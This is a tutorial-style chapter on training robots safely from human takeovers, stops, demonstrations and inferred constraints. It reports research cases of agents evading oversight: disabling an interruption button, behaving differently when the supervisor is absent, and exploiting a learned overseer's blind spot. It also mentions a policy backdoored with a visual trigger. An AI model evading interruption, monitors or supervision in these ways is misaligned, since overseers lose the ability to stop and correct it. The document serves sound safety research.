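*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests this incentive in a small grid of cells. An agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point per step. The direct path crosses a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button on a longer path disables the interruption. If, for illustration, the direct path took 10 steps and the longer one 14, going directly would earn either 40 points or about −100, an average of −30. Pressing the button would earn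 a certain 36, so an agent that maximises its reward would press it.

This agent lacks *safe interruptibility*. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives Orseau and Armstrong's definition, under which the policy an agent learns should have the same expected value whether or not interruptions were allowed in training. The agent should neither seek interruptions nor avoid them. Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, have this property when an interruption only overrides an action. RLIF and RIFT lack it by design, because they penalize interruptions so that the agent can learn from them.

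When someone presses the stop button, the training software has to record how the episode ended. It can treat the stop as *termination*, after which there is no more reward to collect, or as *truncation*, where the recording ends but the algorithm still estimates the reward that would have followed. If e is 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, the critic's target is −e under termination and −e + γV(s′) under truncation, where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state.

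Pronovost and colleagues trained a lander by treating each stop as a termination, with no added penalty. The lander learned to avoid the stops, when it should have stayed close to its prior policy, and its success rate collapsed. Ending the episode took away future reward, which acted as an unintended penalty. If a robot is also stopped for routine reasons, such as battery changes or the end of a shift, those stops are better recorded as truncations without a penalty.

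HIL-SERL can make the opposite error, crediting the robot's approach with a success that came from a rescue. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a solution from TORL-VLA, a system that Zheng and colleagues tested on real robots. Its critic doesn't credit success after an intervention to the policy's actions before the takeover. The robot is then no longer rewarded for needing help, but the critic still needs another signal to learn that the approach was dangerous.

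### When the supervisor leaves

A penalty that comes from a person applies only when that person is present. Leike and colleagues built another grid test around this problem. A shortcut crosses a yellow cell, and stepping on it loses the agent points only when a supervisor is present, which is in half of the episodes. The agent can tell whether the supervisor is there. It maximises its reward by taking the shortcut whenever the supervisor is absent, although the designers want it to behave the same way in both cases.

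How a robot behaves without its supervisor depends partly on whether it is still learning. After training, the policy no longer receives penalties or rewards, so losing the penalty can't change it, but the person's absence can still change what the robot observes. *Parenting* (2019) trained an agent on human feedback in the same grid, using 50 queries with the supervisor always present, and then removed the supervisor. The policy remained optimal in 96 of 100 trials. In the other four, the agent ran into a wall because its input no longer included the markings that showed the supervisor's presence. The equivalent on a real robot would be a supervisor who stands in view of the camera in every training run and is then absent.

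A robot that keeps learning after its supervisor leaves can lose its caution. The classic evidence comes from *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), which tried to train reinforcement learning agents to play video games without ever causing a catastrophe, defined as an outcome the overseer would not accept even at the start of training. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

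The method has three stages.

1. For 4.5 hours, a person watches a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person blocks it, substitutes a safe one and gives the agent a penalty.
2. A neural network called the Blocker learns from the log to predict which actions the person would block. The researchers set its threshold low, accepting some needless blocks in order to miss as few catastrophes as possible.
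3. The Blocker replaces the person for the rest of training, 12 to 24 hours at normal speed, and never stops watching.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fifty-fold, from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001, but the agent still died once every 10,000 frames.

The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game and didn't have to look far ahead. A robot that needs 0.25 m to stop is a harder case, because blocking the action just before contact would be too late.

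#### Why penalised agents returned to the catastrophe

Saunders and colleagues compared this method with agents that nobody blocked after the first stage but that still received a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything these agents could gain in the rest of the episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

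The cause in Pong seems to be *catastrophic forgetting*, where a neural network loses something it has learned while training on other things. An agent that avoids the bottom of the screen stops collecting examples of what happens there. Training on the rest of the game keeps changing the network, and eventually the agent tries the bottom again. It receives the penalty and learns to stay away, and the cycle can repeat.

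To test this, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was there to prevent it. While still learning, the agent made about 1.2 attempts per 100 episodes. Some of these might have been chance, since the agent sampled its actions according to their probabilities. But when it always took the most probable action while still learning, the rate rose to 7.9. With learning switched off, the rate was 0.3 when the agent sampled its actions and zero when it always took the most probable one. During continued training, the probability that the agent assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%.

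The agent's good record under oversight therefore came partly from the Blocker. An engineer who removes the supervisor from a robot should stop training the policy first, or keep a guard in place and test each new version before it runs alone. Old examples of danger also need to stay in the training data, because a replay buffer that discards its oldest steps will eventually discard the takeovers.

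#### When the guard fails

A learned guard can also fail. An early version of the Road Runner Blocker kept deaths rare until about 16 million frames into training, when the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. In this game, a player who dies at the right moment can repeat an easy part of the level and earn more points. The Blocker had learned to prevent the usual way of doing this, but the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker apparently didn't detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

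Training a guard also becomes more expensive as the robot improves. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

C = t × R × N,

where t is the time a person needs per observation, R is the number of observations for each catastrophe and N is the number of catastrophes the guard needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, R was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, R rose to around 100,000. Starting with such an agent would have taken 110 days of watching to collect the same 120 examples. An engineer who wants examples of danger should therefore collect them early in training, in simulation or with harmless obstacles.

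*UniIntervene++* extends the idea of an automated overseer to real robots. Its intervention agent decides when to step in, what correction to make and when to return control, with a person available as backup. Unlike the Blocker, this agent keeps learning along with the policy. That should help it handle new situations the policy encounters, but engineers have to recheck the agent after each update.

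#### Tests on robots without a takeover pedal

In a more recent test, Yin and colleagues evaluated WHIRL on a robot hand with the takeover pedal disabled, so the operator could only press an emergency stop. At the end of training on the drawer-opening task, the operator had controlled 1.8% of the most recent steps with WHIRL, compared with 11.3% with the baseline that learned from takeovers without a world model. In the final trials, without takeovers, WHIRL opened the drawer 19 times out of 20 and the baseline 15.

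Here a lower takeover rate went with better unassisted performance, though the difference of four trials could be due to chance. The operator's strict rule for taking over covered the same events that the final trials counted as failures, apart from timeouts, and the objects and handles stayed within the region used for training. The test is therefore good evidence that the learned behaviour didn't depend on rescue by the operator. It doesn't show whether the robot would be cautious about a hazard that the rule left out, or whether it would be cautious after further unsupervised training.

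### How to read a falling takeover rate

"Takeover rate" can refer to several quantities. *I3L* (2026), a study of robots that move around while handling objects, separately reports the number of takeovers per episode, the share of steps under human control and the duration of takeovers. Ten one-second nudges and one ten-second rescue give the same share of human control, but the rescue is probably stronger evidence of danger.

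The intervention rate also depends on how it is averaged. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines it as the share of steps with an active intervention in each episode, averaged over episodes. Suppose a person controls 50 of the 100 steps in one episode and none of the 900 steps in another. The average over episodes is 25%, but pooling all the steps gives 5%. If the second episode was long because the robot stood still for most of it, the robot gets a better pooled rate for being idle.

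Even a well-defined rate can fall for different reasons. Suppose a robot attempts 400 runs in its first month and makes one dangerous approach in each of 100 of them. The supervisor takes over in 80 of these cases and misses the other 20. In a later month, the supervisor takes over only 20 times. The table shows three possible reasons for the drop, leaving out harmless takeovers.

| | Runs | Dangerous approaches | Takeovers | Missed dangers |
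|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 400 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Later: the robot improved | 400 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Later: the supervisor stopped paying attention | 400 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Later: the robot does less | 100 | 25 | 20 | 5 |

In the last case, the number of runs shows that the robot is doing less, and the rate per run (20%) hasn't changed. Doing less can be harder to spot if the robot still starts every run but drives more slowly, gives up on difficult runs or, like the lander, never approaches the place where it is supposed to work. Completed tasks per hour, broken down by difficulty, would reveal most of this. A slower robot may still be safer, but then the engineer should report that it traded speed for safety.

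To tell whether the robot has improved or the supervisor has become less attentive, the engineer needs a measure of danger that doesn't depend on the supervisor. The braking robot's log contains the distance and speed at every step, so a program can compute the smallest value of d − v²/2a in each run. If takeovers have fallen by three quarters but the robot comes as close to the unsafe set as before, the drop is due to the supervisor becoming less likely to intervene.

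Where no such formula exists, someone other than the supervisor can review a random sample of the runs without a takeover. If the supervisor was inattentive, 80 of these 380 runs contain a missed danger, so a sample of 30 should include about six of them. If the robot really improved, only 5 of the 380 contain one, and a sample of 30 will probably include none.

Supervisors can also change when they intervene without becoming careless. In the tunnel study, Jiang and colleagues found that more experienced participants waited longer before stepping in, so a team's takeover rate may fall simply because its members have gained experience. *I3L* accordingly tracks the cumulative share of human control separately for each operator. Takeovers should also be counted separately by reason, with attention to the rate of those coded as "danger". Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often react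 to stalled progress, so a robot that stalls less will need fewer takeovers even if it is just as dangerous as before.

In a robot-gated system, the intervention rate also depends on the threshold for requesting help. Raising the threshold reduces requests even if the robot's driving doesn't change. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* therefore recommends reporting intervention figures with the detector's specification and the data used to calibrate it. Gao and colleagues likewise warn that withholding necessary help to reduce interventions can make a robot less safe.

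The robot may well improve while its supervisor becomes less attentive, since a supervisor who rarely sees a problem has less reason to keep looking. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the need for constant vigilance limits how long people can supervise training. An engineer can measure attention directly by occasionally staging harmless problems, such as having the robot drive at a foam block. If the supervisor catches 4 of 20 staged approaches, they are probably catching about a fifth of the real ones too, so 20 takeovers would suggest around 100 dangerous approaches, as many as in the first month.

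## Copying careful demonstrations directly

Takeovers reveal only the dangers that a supervisor notices and stops, while a careful demonstration also reflects dangers that the demonstrator avoids from the start. The simplest way to use this information is behaviour cloning. An exact copy would keep the demonstrator's safety margin without the robot having to learn the reason for it. In practice, no copy is exact, and the errors can use up that margin.

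### How copying errors use up the margin

Suppose a demonstrator stops the braking robot many times, with a mean clearance of 0.30 m and a standard deviation of 0.05 m. A clone adds its own error, which is independent of the demonstrator's variation and has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10 m. The clone's mean clearance is still 0.30 m, but the standard deviation rises to √(0.05² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.11 m. The first three rows of the table assume that clearances follow a normal distribution.

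| Who stops the robot | Mean clearance | Closer than 0.10 m | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.30 m | 0.003% | one in a billion |
| Clone | 0.30 m | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Clone without the demonstrator's variation | 0.30 m | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Clone with rare large errors | 0.30 m | 1.8% | 1.1% |

A contact rate of 0.4% means about one collision in every 270 stops, which comparing average clearances would not reveal. An engineer would have to raise the clone's mean clearance to about 0.55 m to make its close stops as rare as the demonstrator's.

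The third row covers a clone that always aims for the demonstrator's average, which training on squared error encourages. It does a little better because its own error is the only remaining source of variation. In the last row, the error has a standard deviation of 0.05 m in 19 of 20 stops and 0.39 m in the other. The overall spread is the same as in the second row, but contact is three times as likely, so the normal assumption is least reliable for the rare events that matter most.

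Research on risk-averse imitation gives some reason to expect rare large errors. *RAIL* (2017) found that policies trained with GAIL, a different imitation method from cloning, had runs that went very badly more often than the experts did on most tasks.

The cloning loss treats errors that reduce the margin the same as equal-sized errors that increase it. An action that would stop the robot 0.10 m too close gets the same squared error as one that would stop it 0.10 m too far away, if both differ equally from the demonstrator's action. The loss also gives every recorded state the same weight, although careful demonstrations contain few of the states where a mistake would be serious.

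A low error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a policy will avoid collisions. *AirPlayground* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) trained drone policies on successful flights by a planning program that kept a margin from obstacles. In scenes from the training set, one cloned policy's predictions over the next 0.2 seconds were off by an average of only 0.54 cm, yet it collided in 49% of flights. Another policy, ViNT, had 13 times the prediction error but collided in 36%. The collision rates also reflect drift over hundreds of control steps, so they don't measure the loss of margin alone.

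*PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a driving policy that sometimes planned a path around an obstacle but returned to its lane too early and grazed it. The expert program it learned from used the same controller and didn't have this problem, so the fault was in the policy's planned path. The expert passed very close to obstacles, so even a small error in copying it could cause a collision.

### Putting more margin into the training data

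If copying a demonstration will reduce its safety margin, the demonstrator can leave a larger margin. *Efficient World-Model Planning via Physics-Guided Search Distillation* (2026) tested this on policies that repair driving paths a car could not execute. One set of policies learned from repairs that changed the path as little as possible, and the other learned from repairs that left room at the edge of the road. The second set raised median clearance from 4.32 to 16.45 cm, and clearance increased for 228 of the 241 paths.

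But a quarter of the paths still had a clearance of roughly zero or less. The larger margin in the training data raised the typical clearance much more reliably than it removed the worst cases. The paths were deliberately hard, and the teacher was a search program, so the figures don't predict how well a margin would carry over from a human teacher.

A system trained by copying can even keep a safety margin that depends on something it cannot observe directly. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trained a camera-based safety filter, which changes a robot's commands when they would bring the robot too close to something. The filter learned to copy a program that estimated people's velocities and left extra room for uncertainty in the estimate.

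| | Teacher's collisions with people | Student's collisions with people |
|---|---|---|
| With the extra room | 7.3% | 10.8% |
| Without it | 12.1% | 15.3% |

The extra room lowered the student's collision rate by 4.5 percentage points, nearly as much as the teacher's (4.8). With or without the extra room, copying errors made the student's collision rate about three points higher than the teacher's.

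With a larger margin, the robot takes wider paths and may refuse gaps that it could pass through safely. Asking demonstrators to be extra careful also leaves the recordings with even fewer examples from inside the margin.

### Correcting the loss where errors matter

Another approach is to make the policy more accurate where accuracy matters. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measure a state's *criticality* as the most that a small error in the expert's action can worsen the outcome:

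C(s) = max over δ of Q(s, a + δ) − Q(s, a).

Here, a is the expert's action, δ is an error within a set limit, and a higher Q means that failure is more likely. To estimate Q, the researchers train an adversary to make the task fail by adding small errors to a cloned policy's actions. Training can then give critical states more weight.

In a simulated hammering task, criticality peaked as the gripper lined up with the handle, just before it touched anything. Simpler measures, such as distance to the object or the size of the action, peaked elsewhere. Ciftci and colleagues report that the new weights improved the cloned policies, but their measure is about failed tasks, not harm.

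Weights can only emphasise states that the recording contains. If the braking demonstrator's reserve is large enough to absorb every error the adversary may add, all the recorded states will appear to tolerate errors. The measure would then give no special importance to braking at 0.55 m, even though braking there keeps the reserve intact.

Getting data from inside the margin requires pushing the robot there. *SAFE-GIL* (2024) disturbs the expert's commands to steer the robot as directly as possible towards the failure set. The expert's own action in each state becomes the training label, so the policy learns what to do after a mistake. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) does the same, but with a disturbance limit that varies at random from step to step.

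These disturbances push the robot toward danger, unlike the random noise an engineer might add during recording. They would produce examples of the braking robot moving at 1 m/s at 0.40 m, with the expert's response. However, they require a way to calculate which direction is dangerous, and they reduce the demonstrator's real safety margin during recording. With a human demonstrator, a simulator or a foam obstacle would be a sensible place to start.

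#### A penalty for errors in the dangerous direction

Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, change the loss itself. For each training example, they minimise

(policy's action − expert's action)² − λ log p,

where p is the estimated probability that the action leads to a safe state and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A state counts as safe if the car can still reach its goal without breaking a constraint, such as hitting the edge of the track.

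Suppose two actions differ from the expert's by 0.2, one towards a wall and one away from it. Both have a cloning error of 0.04. If p is 0.80 for the first action and 0.99 for the second, with λ = 1 the total losses are about 0.26 and 0.05. Minimising the total loss therefore favours mistakes that lead away from the wall.

A classifier estimates p, and it needs examples of unsafe states. A careful demonstrator supplies none, so the researchers collected them by letting a mixture of the expert and the learner drive in simulation, where some laps failed. Every state in a successful lap counts as safe. A failed lap can start safely, so the method discards any of its states that lie between nearby safe states and labels the rest as unsafe.

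When racing from camera images and velocity measurements, the safer policy completed 50 consecutive laps within 80 rounds of training. A policy trained on the ordinary loss never completed more than 10 in a row. The safer policy was slower than the expert, averaging 5.665 seconds per lap compared with 4.805. When the policy received the car's full state instead, its lap times were similar to the ordinary clone's and varied less between laps.

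The 50 laps are weaker evidence than they seem. All tests began from the same position, and Cao and colleagues stopped training when performance peaked, because it varied a lot between rounds. They also expect performance to drop on a real car.

The penalty discourages entering the unsafe set more than it preserves a demonstrator's margin. If p is almost 1 for stopping 0.05 m from the obstacle, it can hardly be higher for stopping at 0.30 m, so the penalty is close to zero for both. Only the cloning term favours 0.30 m. To preserve the margin through the penalty, engineers would have to decide how much margin the robot needs and train the classifier to treat anything smaller as a violation.

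### Reading precision from a person's speed

People often slow down when there is little room for error. Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, use this habit to decide when a robot should ask for help. Their method, DPIIL, learns the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the demonstrator's speed in each state. It then calculates

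risk = (variance across an ensemble of policies) / (μ + σ).

Suppose the person moves at 0.20 m/s in open space, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, and at 0.04 m/s in a narrow gap, with a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s. The same ensemble variance then produces five times as much risk in the gap. This helps with the docking robot from earlier, whose ensemble variance is low near the charging station. If the demonstrator always docks slowly, even a small variance is enough to trigger a request.

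In a simulated task that involved passing through narrow openings, DPIIL succeeded in 96% of training runs, compared with 73% for EnsembleDAgger and 78% for ThriftyDAgger. The expert was a program written to slow down near walls, so the simulation built in the habit DPIIL relies on.

The tests with people are more informative. Four people with robotics experience taught an arm to thread a ring onto a peg with 2 mm of clearance. The arm followed a ring in the person's hand, so it moved as fast as the hand did. Every DPIIL training run succeeded, compared with 40% of EnsembleDAgger's, and DPIIL needed slightly fewer interventions (16.0 per person, compared with 20.3). In ten tests per person without help, DPIIL's policies succeeded every time, EnsembleDAgger's succeeded 55% of the time, and those trained by plain cloning never succeeded.

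All four people had practised until they succeeded consistently, which probably made their speed a better guide to the required precision. Someone in a hurry may move fast even where precision matters, as Oh and Matsubara acknowledge. People also slow down when tired or unsure of the controls.

A person's speed may not reflect the safety margin they keep. Someone carrying a pan past a child may keep the same pace but take a wider path. Someone threading a ring may move slowly because the task is fiddly, even though a mistake would hurt nobody. Oh and Matsubara use low speed only as a reason to call for help, so a false alarm wastes some human effort. Errors would have worse consequences if a policy treated slow movement as proof of danger or fast movement as proof of safety.

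### Keeping the robot near familiar views

If a clone is reliable near its demonstrations, a second controller can try to keep it there. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, build a "safe set" of robot positions for policies that work from camera images. They take positions from the demonstrations, generate variations on them, and give each candidate two scores, one for how well the camera can see the task's target and one for how closely the view resembles those in the demonstrations. The product of the two scores determines whether the position belongs to the set. When the policy's next action would take the robot out of the set, a recovery controller makes the smallest change to the action that should keep the robot inside.

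In the largest set of trials on a real candy-sorting arm, the recovery controller raised one policy's success rate from 60% to 87% and another's from 70% to 85%. When the researchers disturbed the arm and added unfamiliar objects, the first policy's success rate fell to 42% without the controller but was 84% with it.

However, "safe" has a narrow meaning here. Ahmed and colleagues guarantee, under their assumptions, that a policy will achieve its best success rate, but a policy with an 87% success rate still fails 13% of the time. Their method checks the height above the table but doesn't rule out collisions with other objects, so a gripper with a perfect view of the candy can still knock over a glass.

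The set also contains positions and orientations but no speeds, so it cannot distinguish a safe speed from an unsafe one at the same position. In the braking example, 0.20 m from the obstacle is safe at 0.5 m/s but unsafe at 1 m/s. Familiar views are a useful condition for trusting the policy, but an engineer would still need to check stopping distance separately.

Anyone who reimplements the recovery controller should also check the sign in its published formula. The theory requires h to rise when the robot is at the edge of the set, so that the robot moves back inside, but the formula only allows h to fall or stay the same there.

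### When the demonstrator had help

If software assists during recording, some or all of the safety margin in a demonstration may come from the software rather than the demonstrator. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019), 20 people flew a simulated lunar lander across a boundary, with and without a safety assistant. The assistant had no information about where they wanted to go. It blocked commands that worked against its own safety controller and took control when the lander came too close to an obstacle.

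With assistance, 96.0% of flights were safe and successful, compared with 38.5% without it. Among the successful flights in the open environment, the assisted ones lasted 27.0 seconds on average, compared with 15.5 for the unassisted ones. They also ended much closer to upright, and at 7.9 m/s instead of 23.6.

Much of the caution in the assisted recordings came from the assistant, which took control at a distance the researchers had chosen by trial. A policy cloned from these recordings would therefore partly copy a software setting. An engineer who saw only these recordings could conclude that the participants themselves were slow, careful pilots.

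The clone could also depend on the assistant. In the environment with a narrow passage, it failed to avoid the obstacles when it flew alone, even though it was trained on assisted flights that had avoided them. It could get through with the assistant switched back on. Broad and colleagues show successful flights but don't give collision rates, so we don't know how often each version failed.

There are good reasons to use assistance anyway. Participants who had practised with it got through the narrow passage in 18% of their unaided flights, while those who flew unaided first never did. And if a person can't demonstrate a task safely alone, there may be no recording without assistance.

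If an assistant can change the person's commands during a demonstration, the log should record both the person's command and the one that reached the robot. Where the two differ, the example reflects the assistant's limits rather than the person's caution. If the clone learned from assisted demonstrations, it also makes sense to keep the assistant running after training, or to test the clone on its own before removing the assistant.

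### Demonstrating the stop itself

In the cases above, the robot has to learn caution from the way someone does a task. An engineer can also provide examples of the protective response itself. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a *vision-language-action model*, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Its method, SAFI, teaches the model to stop a prohibited task and keep hold of whatever is in the gripper.

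One method starts with recordings of a prohibited task, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. It keeps the images and instruction but replaces the actions with commands that hold the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. The policy trains on these examples together with ordinary recordings of permitted tasks. A script writes the new actions, so no person demonstrates stopping.

The researchers tested the retrained policy in simulation by letting the original policy begin the prohibited task and then switching control to the retrained one. The original policy finished the task in 99.7% of runs when left in control. With SAFI, completion fell to 1.3%, and the researchers recorded no drops or falls. Success on permitted tasks remained above 93%.

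A robot can leave a task unfinished without stopping safely. Another policy, which had learned to return the arm to its starting position, never completed the bottle task, but when it took over midway through, 65% of the runs ended in a physical incident, such as dropping the bottle.

The most useful result for anyone recording protective behaviour is that a policy that has learned to hold in one part of a task may carry on in another. Policies trained on examples of holding only from before the gripper closed did not start the prohibited task, but if they gained control after it was under way, they completed it in 98.7% to 100% of runs. When the researchers spread the same number of examples over the whole task, completion fell to 0.6%.

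This approach also requires that holding still be the right response. Liu and colleagues selected tasks on which a scripted hold caused no incident, which excludes cases such as a robot supporting something unstable. The learned hold was also imperfect. On one bowl-placing task, when the test ran twice as long, completion after a midway switch rose from 27.5% to 37.5%, and the share of runs with the gripper still touching the bowl fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. All the results come from simulation and a single training seed.

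SAFI teaches the policy how to respond to a prohibited task, but not how to recognise danger. Engineers choose the prohibited task before training, so the policy would refuse to put the bottle on the rack even if the rack were safe. The training data also has no examples of stopping a permitted task because someone's hand is in the way.

In a second experiment, the signal to stop was an object instead of an instruction. An attacker had trained the original policy to move a box to a forbidden place whenever the box was in view. After retraining, the policy held still in 87.5% of runs with the box in view and succeeded at 96% of ordinary tasks without it. The policy had learned to connect a visible cue with holding still, but the training labels determined which cue it learned. A cue that merely accompanied danger would have produced the same low training error.

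To learn when to stop, a policy needs demonstrations of similar situations that call for different responses. For example, every recording could use the same bottle, rack and instruction, but half could have a person's hand in the way. The demonstrator would hold the bottle still when the hand was there and put it on the rack when it wasn't.

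## Inferring the constraint behind careful demonstrations

A cloned policy copies what the demonstrator did, and its errors use up the safety margin. Constraint inference instead estimates what the demonstrator refused to do. If the estimate is right, the robot can work out its own way of doing a task, even one that nobody demonstrated, while avoiding the same things.

Safe demonstrations never show the forbidden behaviour, so the estimate needs other information, usually the task's reward. If a demonstrator passes up behaviour that would have earned more reward, they probably have a reason. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whatever its task. If the only reward were for clearing the table quickly, the best policy might be to throw the plates into the sink.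 A person carries them instead, which suggests that throwing them is forbidden.

Suppose the braking robot is rewarded for reaching the obstacle quickly. The policy that maximises this reward never brakes, whereas the demonstrator brakes at 0.55 m. They behave differently only within the last 0.55 m, so the constraint must forbid something the policy does there.

### Alternating between a policy and a constraint

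Kim and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure that alternates between training a policy and choosing a constraint.

1. Start with a guess, such as a constraint that forbids nothing.
2. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
3. Compare all the policies trained so far with the demonstrations, and choose the constraint that penalises the policies most relative to the demonstrator.
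4. Return to step 2. After the last round, keep the constraint that does best on validation data.

Let c(s, a) be the cost that a constraint assigns to action a in state s, and let J(π, c) be the expected total cost of a policy π over an episode. Step 2 trains a policy on the reward r − λc, raising the weight λ while the policy's cost exceeds the permitted limit. Step 3 chooses c to maximise J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), averaged over the trained policies, where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The average includes older policies because c could otherwise stop penalising a prohibited action as soon as the latest policy avoided it.

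In the braking example, suppose every candidate constraint has the form "keep at least m metres beyond your stopping distance", with a penalty of 1 for each second of violation. The first policy never brakes. At 1 m/s, it violates the constraint for the last 0.25 + m metres, so its penalty is 0.25 + m. The demonstrator keeps 0.30 m in reserve, so its penalty is zero as long as m is at most 0.30. The version of the procedure for several tasks considers only constraints that the demonstrator satisfies, so it picks the largest value allowed, m = 0.30. The next policy brakes at 0.55 m, which makes it indistinguishable from the demonstrator.

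The procedure finds the 0.30 m reserve only because the candidates already included the formula for stopping distance. If the candidates had the form "brake whenever the obstacle is within x metres", the same comparison would give x = 0.55, which is the rule that made the robot crash at 2 m/s in the first section. The engineer's choice of candidates therefore determines which of these rules the robot learns.

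Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the chosen constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and violates the true constraint only slightly more. This holds even if the demonstrator isn't the best possible. The procedure may still not find the true constraint, because two constraints that differ only in states the demonstrator never visits fit the data equally well.

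The researchers tested the procedure on a simulated four-legged robot, where the true constraint was either a speed limit or a line that the robot must not cross. When the candidate constraints were simple linear functions of speed or position, the learned constraint converged to the true one. When they added noise to the expert's actions, the procedure no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the trained policy still got more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

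### Why one task is not enough

If the demonstrations cover only one task, the easiest way to separate the policy from the demonstrator is to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. The braking robot's demonstrator never turned left, for instance, so a flexible enough constraint might forbid left turns. This would do no harm while the robot drives straight at the obstacle, but it could make the next task impossible.

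Kim and colleagues therefore use demonstrations of several tasks that have different rewards but share a safety constraint. If a demonstrator turns left in any of these tasks, the inferred constraint cannot forbid left turns everywhere.

The experiment used a simulated maze whose walls the robot could pass through, at a cost of 1 for each step inside a wall. Each of the ten tasks was to cross the maze to a different goal. The learner was given the rewards and an expert's runs, but no information about the walls. A constraint network trained on one task placed walls where there were none, which would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs didn't work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze, and the policies trained with it matched the expert's performance and violations after one round.

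The number of tasks needed depends on the aim. Kim and colleagues' proof that the constraint can be identified exactly requires as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must be able to earn a higher reward by violating the constraint. For a robot with 100 positions and four actions, that means 400 policies. They consider exact identification too strong a goal and prove a weaker result, that a constraint learned from enough tasks drawn at random from some distribution works well on average for new tasks from the same distribution. Because this result covers only average performance, the robot could still be dangerous on a rare task.

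The maze result shows that demonstrations of several tasks can remove prohibitions wrongly inferred from one task. It doesn't test whether the method can separate a person's safety margin from the danger it guards against, because the experts in these experiments were programs trained under the true constraint and gained nothing by staying further from a wall than the constraint required.

### Why a reward alone can be unsafe

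The alternating procedure requires a known reward for every demonstration, which is often unrealistic. One driver may be in a hurry while another wants a smooth ride, and the recordings don't show what each driver wanted.

A natural response is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. The inferred reward would presumably be low wherever the demonstrator saw danger. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use an example with one state and two actions to prove that this method can produce unsafe policies.

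Their example can be illustrated with a delivery robot that can take either of two corridors. The residents of each corridor will tolerate at most half of the robot's trips, so the only acceptable policy is to use each corridor half the time. For that policy to be optimal, both corridors must have the same reward, since otherwise the robot would do better by always choosing the more rewarding one. But then sending every trip down the first corridor is also optimal, so no reward for individual trips can rule out breaking the limit.

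Adding a shared penalty to each task's reward doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the first task rewards both corridors equally and the second task gives one more point for the second corridor. An even split is optimal in both tasks only if the penalties for the two corridors are equal in the first task and differ by one point in the second, which is impossible with a single shared penalty.

The proof concerns limits on how often something happens. A rule such as "never touch the obstacle" is easier to express because a large enough penalty for contact will enforce it, but how large the penalty must be depends on the task. If the penalty for entering the reserve is 5 points, a robot that could gain 3 points by entering will stay out, but one that could gain 8 will go in. Kim and colleagues' procedure avoids this problem by adjusting the weight λ separately for each task.

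Lindner and colleagues saw the same weakness in a driving simulator. Policies trained on inferred rewards usually avoided crashes, but they ignored speed limits and distances to other cars when these conflicted with the reward. They broke the constraints much more often on a new task, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

### CoCoRL: mixtures of safe demonstrations

Lindner and colleagues' alternative, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), needs no rewards for the demonstrations. It describes each demonstrator by a list of averages, such as how often they drove too fast or too close to another car. The method assumes that the demonstrators share some unknown limits, and that each limit applies to a weighted sum of these averages.

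Suppose driver A is too close to another car in 16% of time steps and speeding in 2%, while driver B is too close in 4% and speeding in 18%. Both are safe, though we don't know the limits. Now toss a coin before every trip to decide who drives. On average, the car is too close 10% of the time and speeding 10% of the time. If J(A) and J(B) are the two drivers' costs under any of the limits and ξ is the limit itself, the mixture's cost is

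½J(A) + ½J(B) ≤ ½ξ + ½ξ = ξ.

The mixture is therefore safe too, as is any mixture with other proportions or any number of drivers. Because the costs depend only on the averages, a different policy with the same averages is also safe. The set of all possible mixtures is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations. CoCoRL computes the hull's boundaries and uses them as constraints when training a policy for the new task. Without further assumptions, no larger set is guaranteed to be safe.

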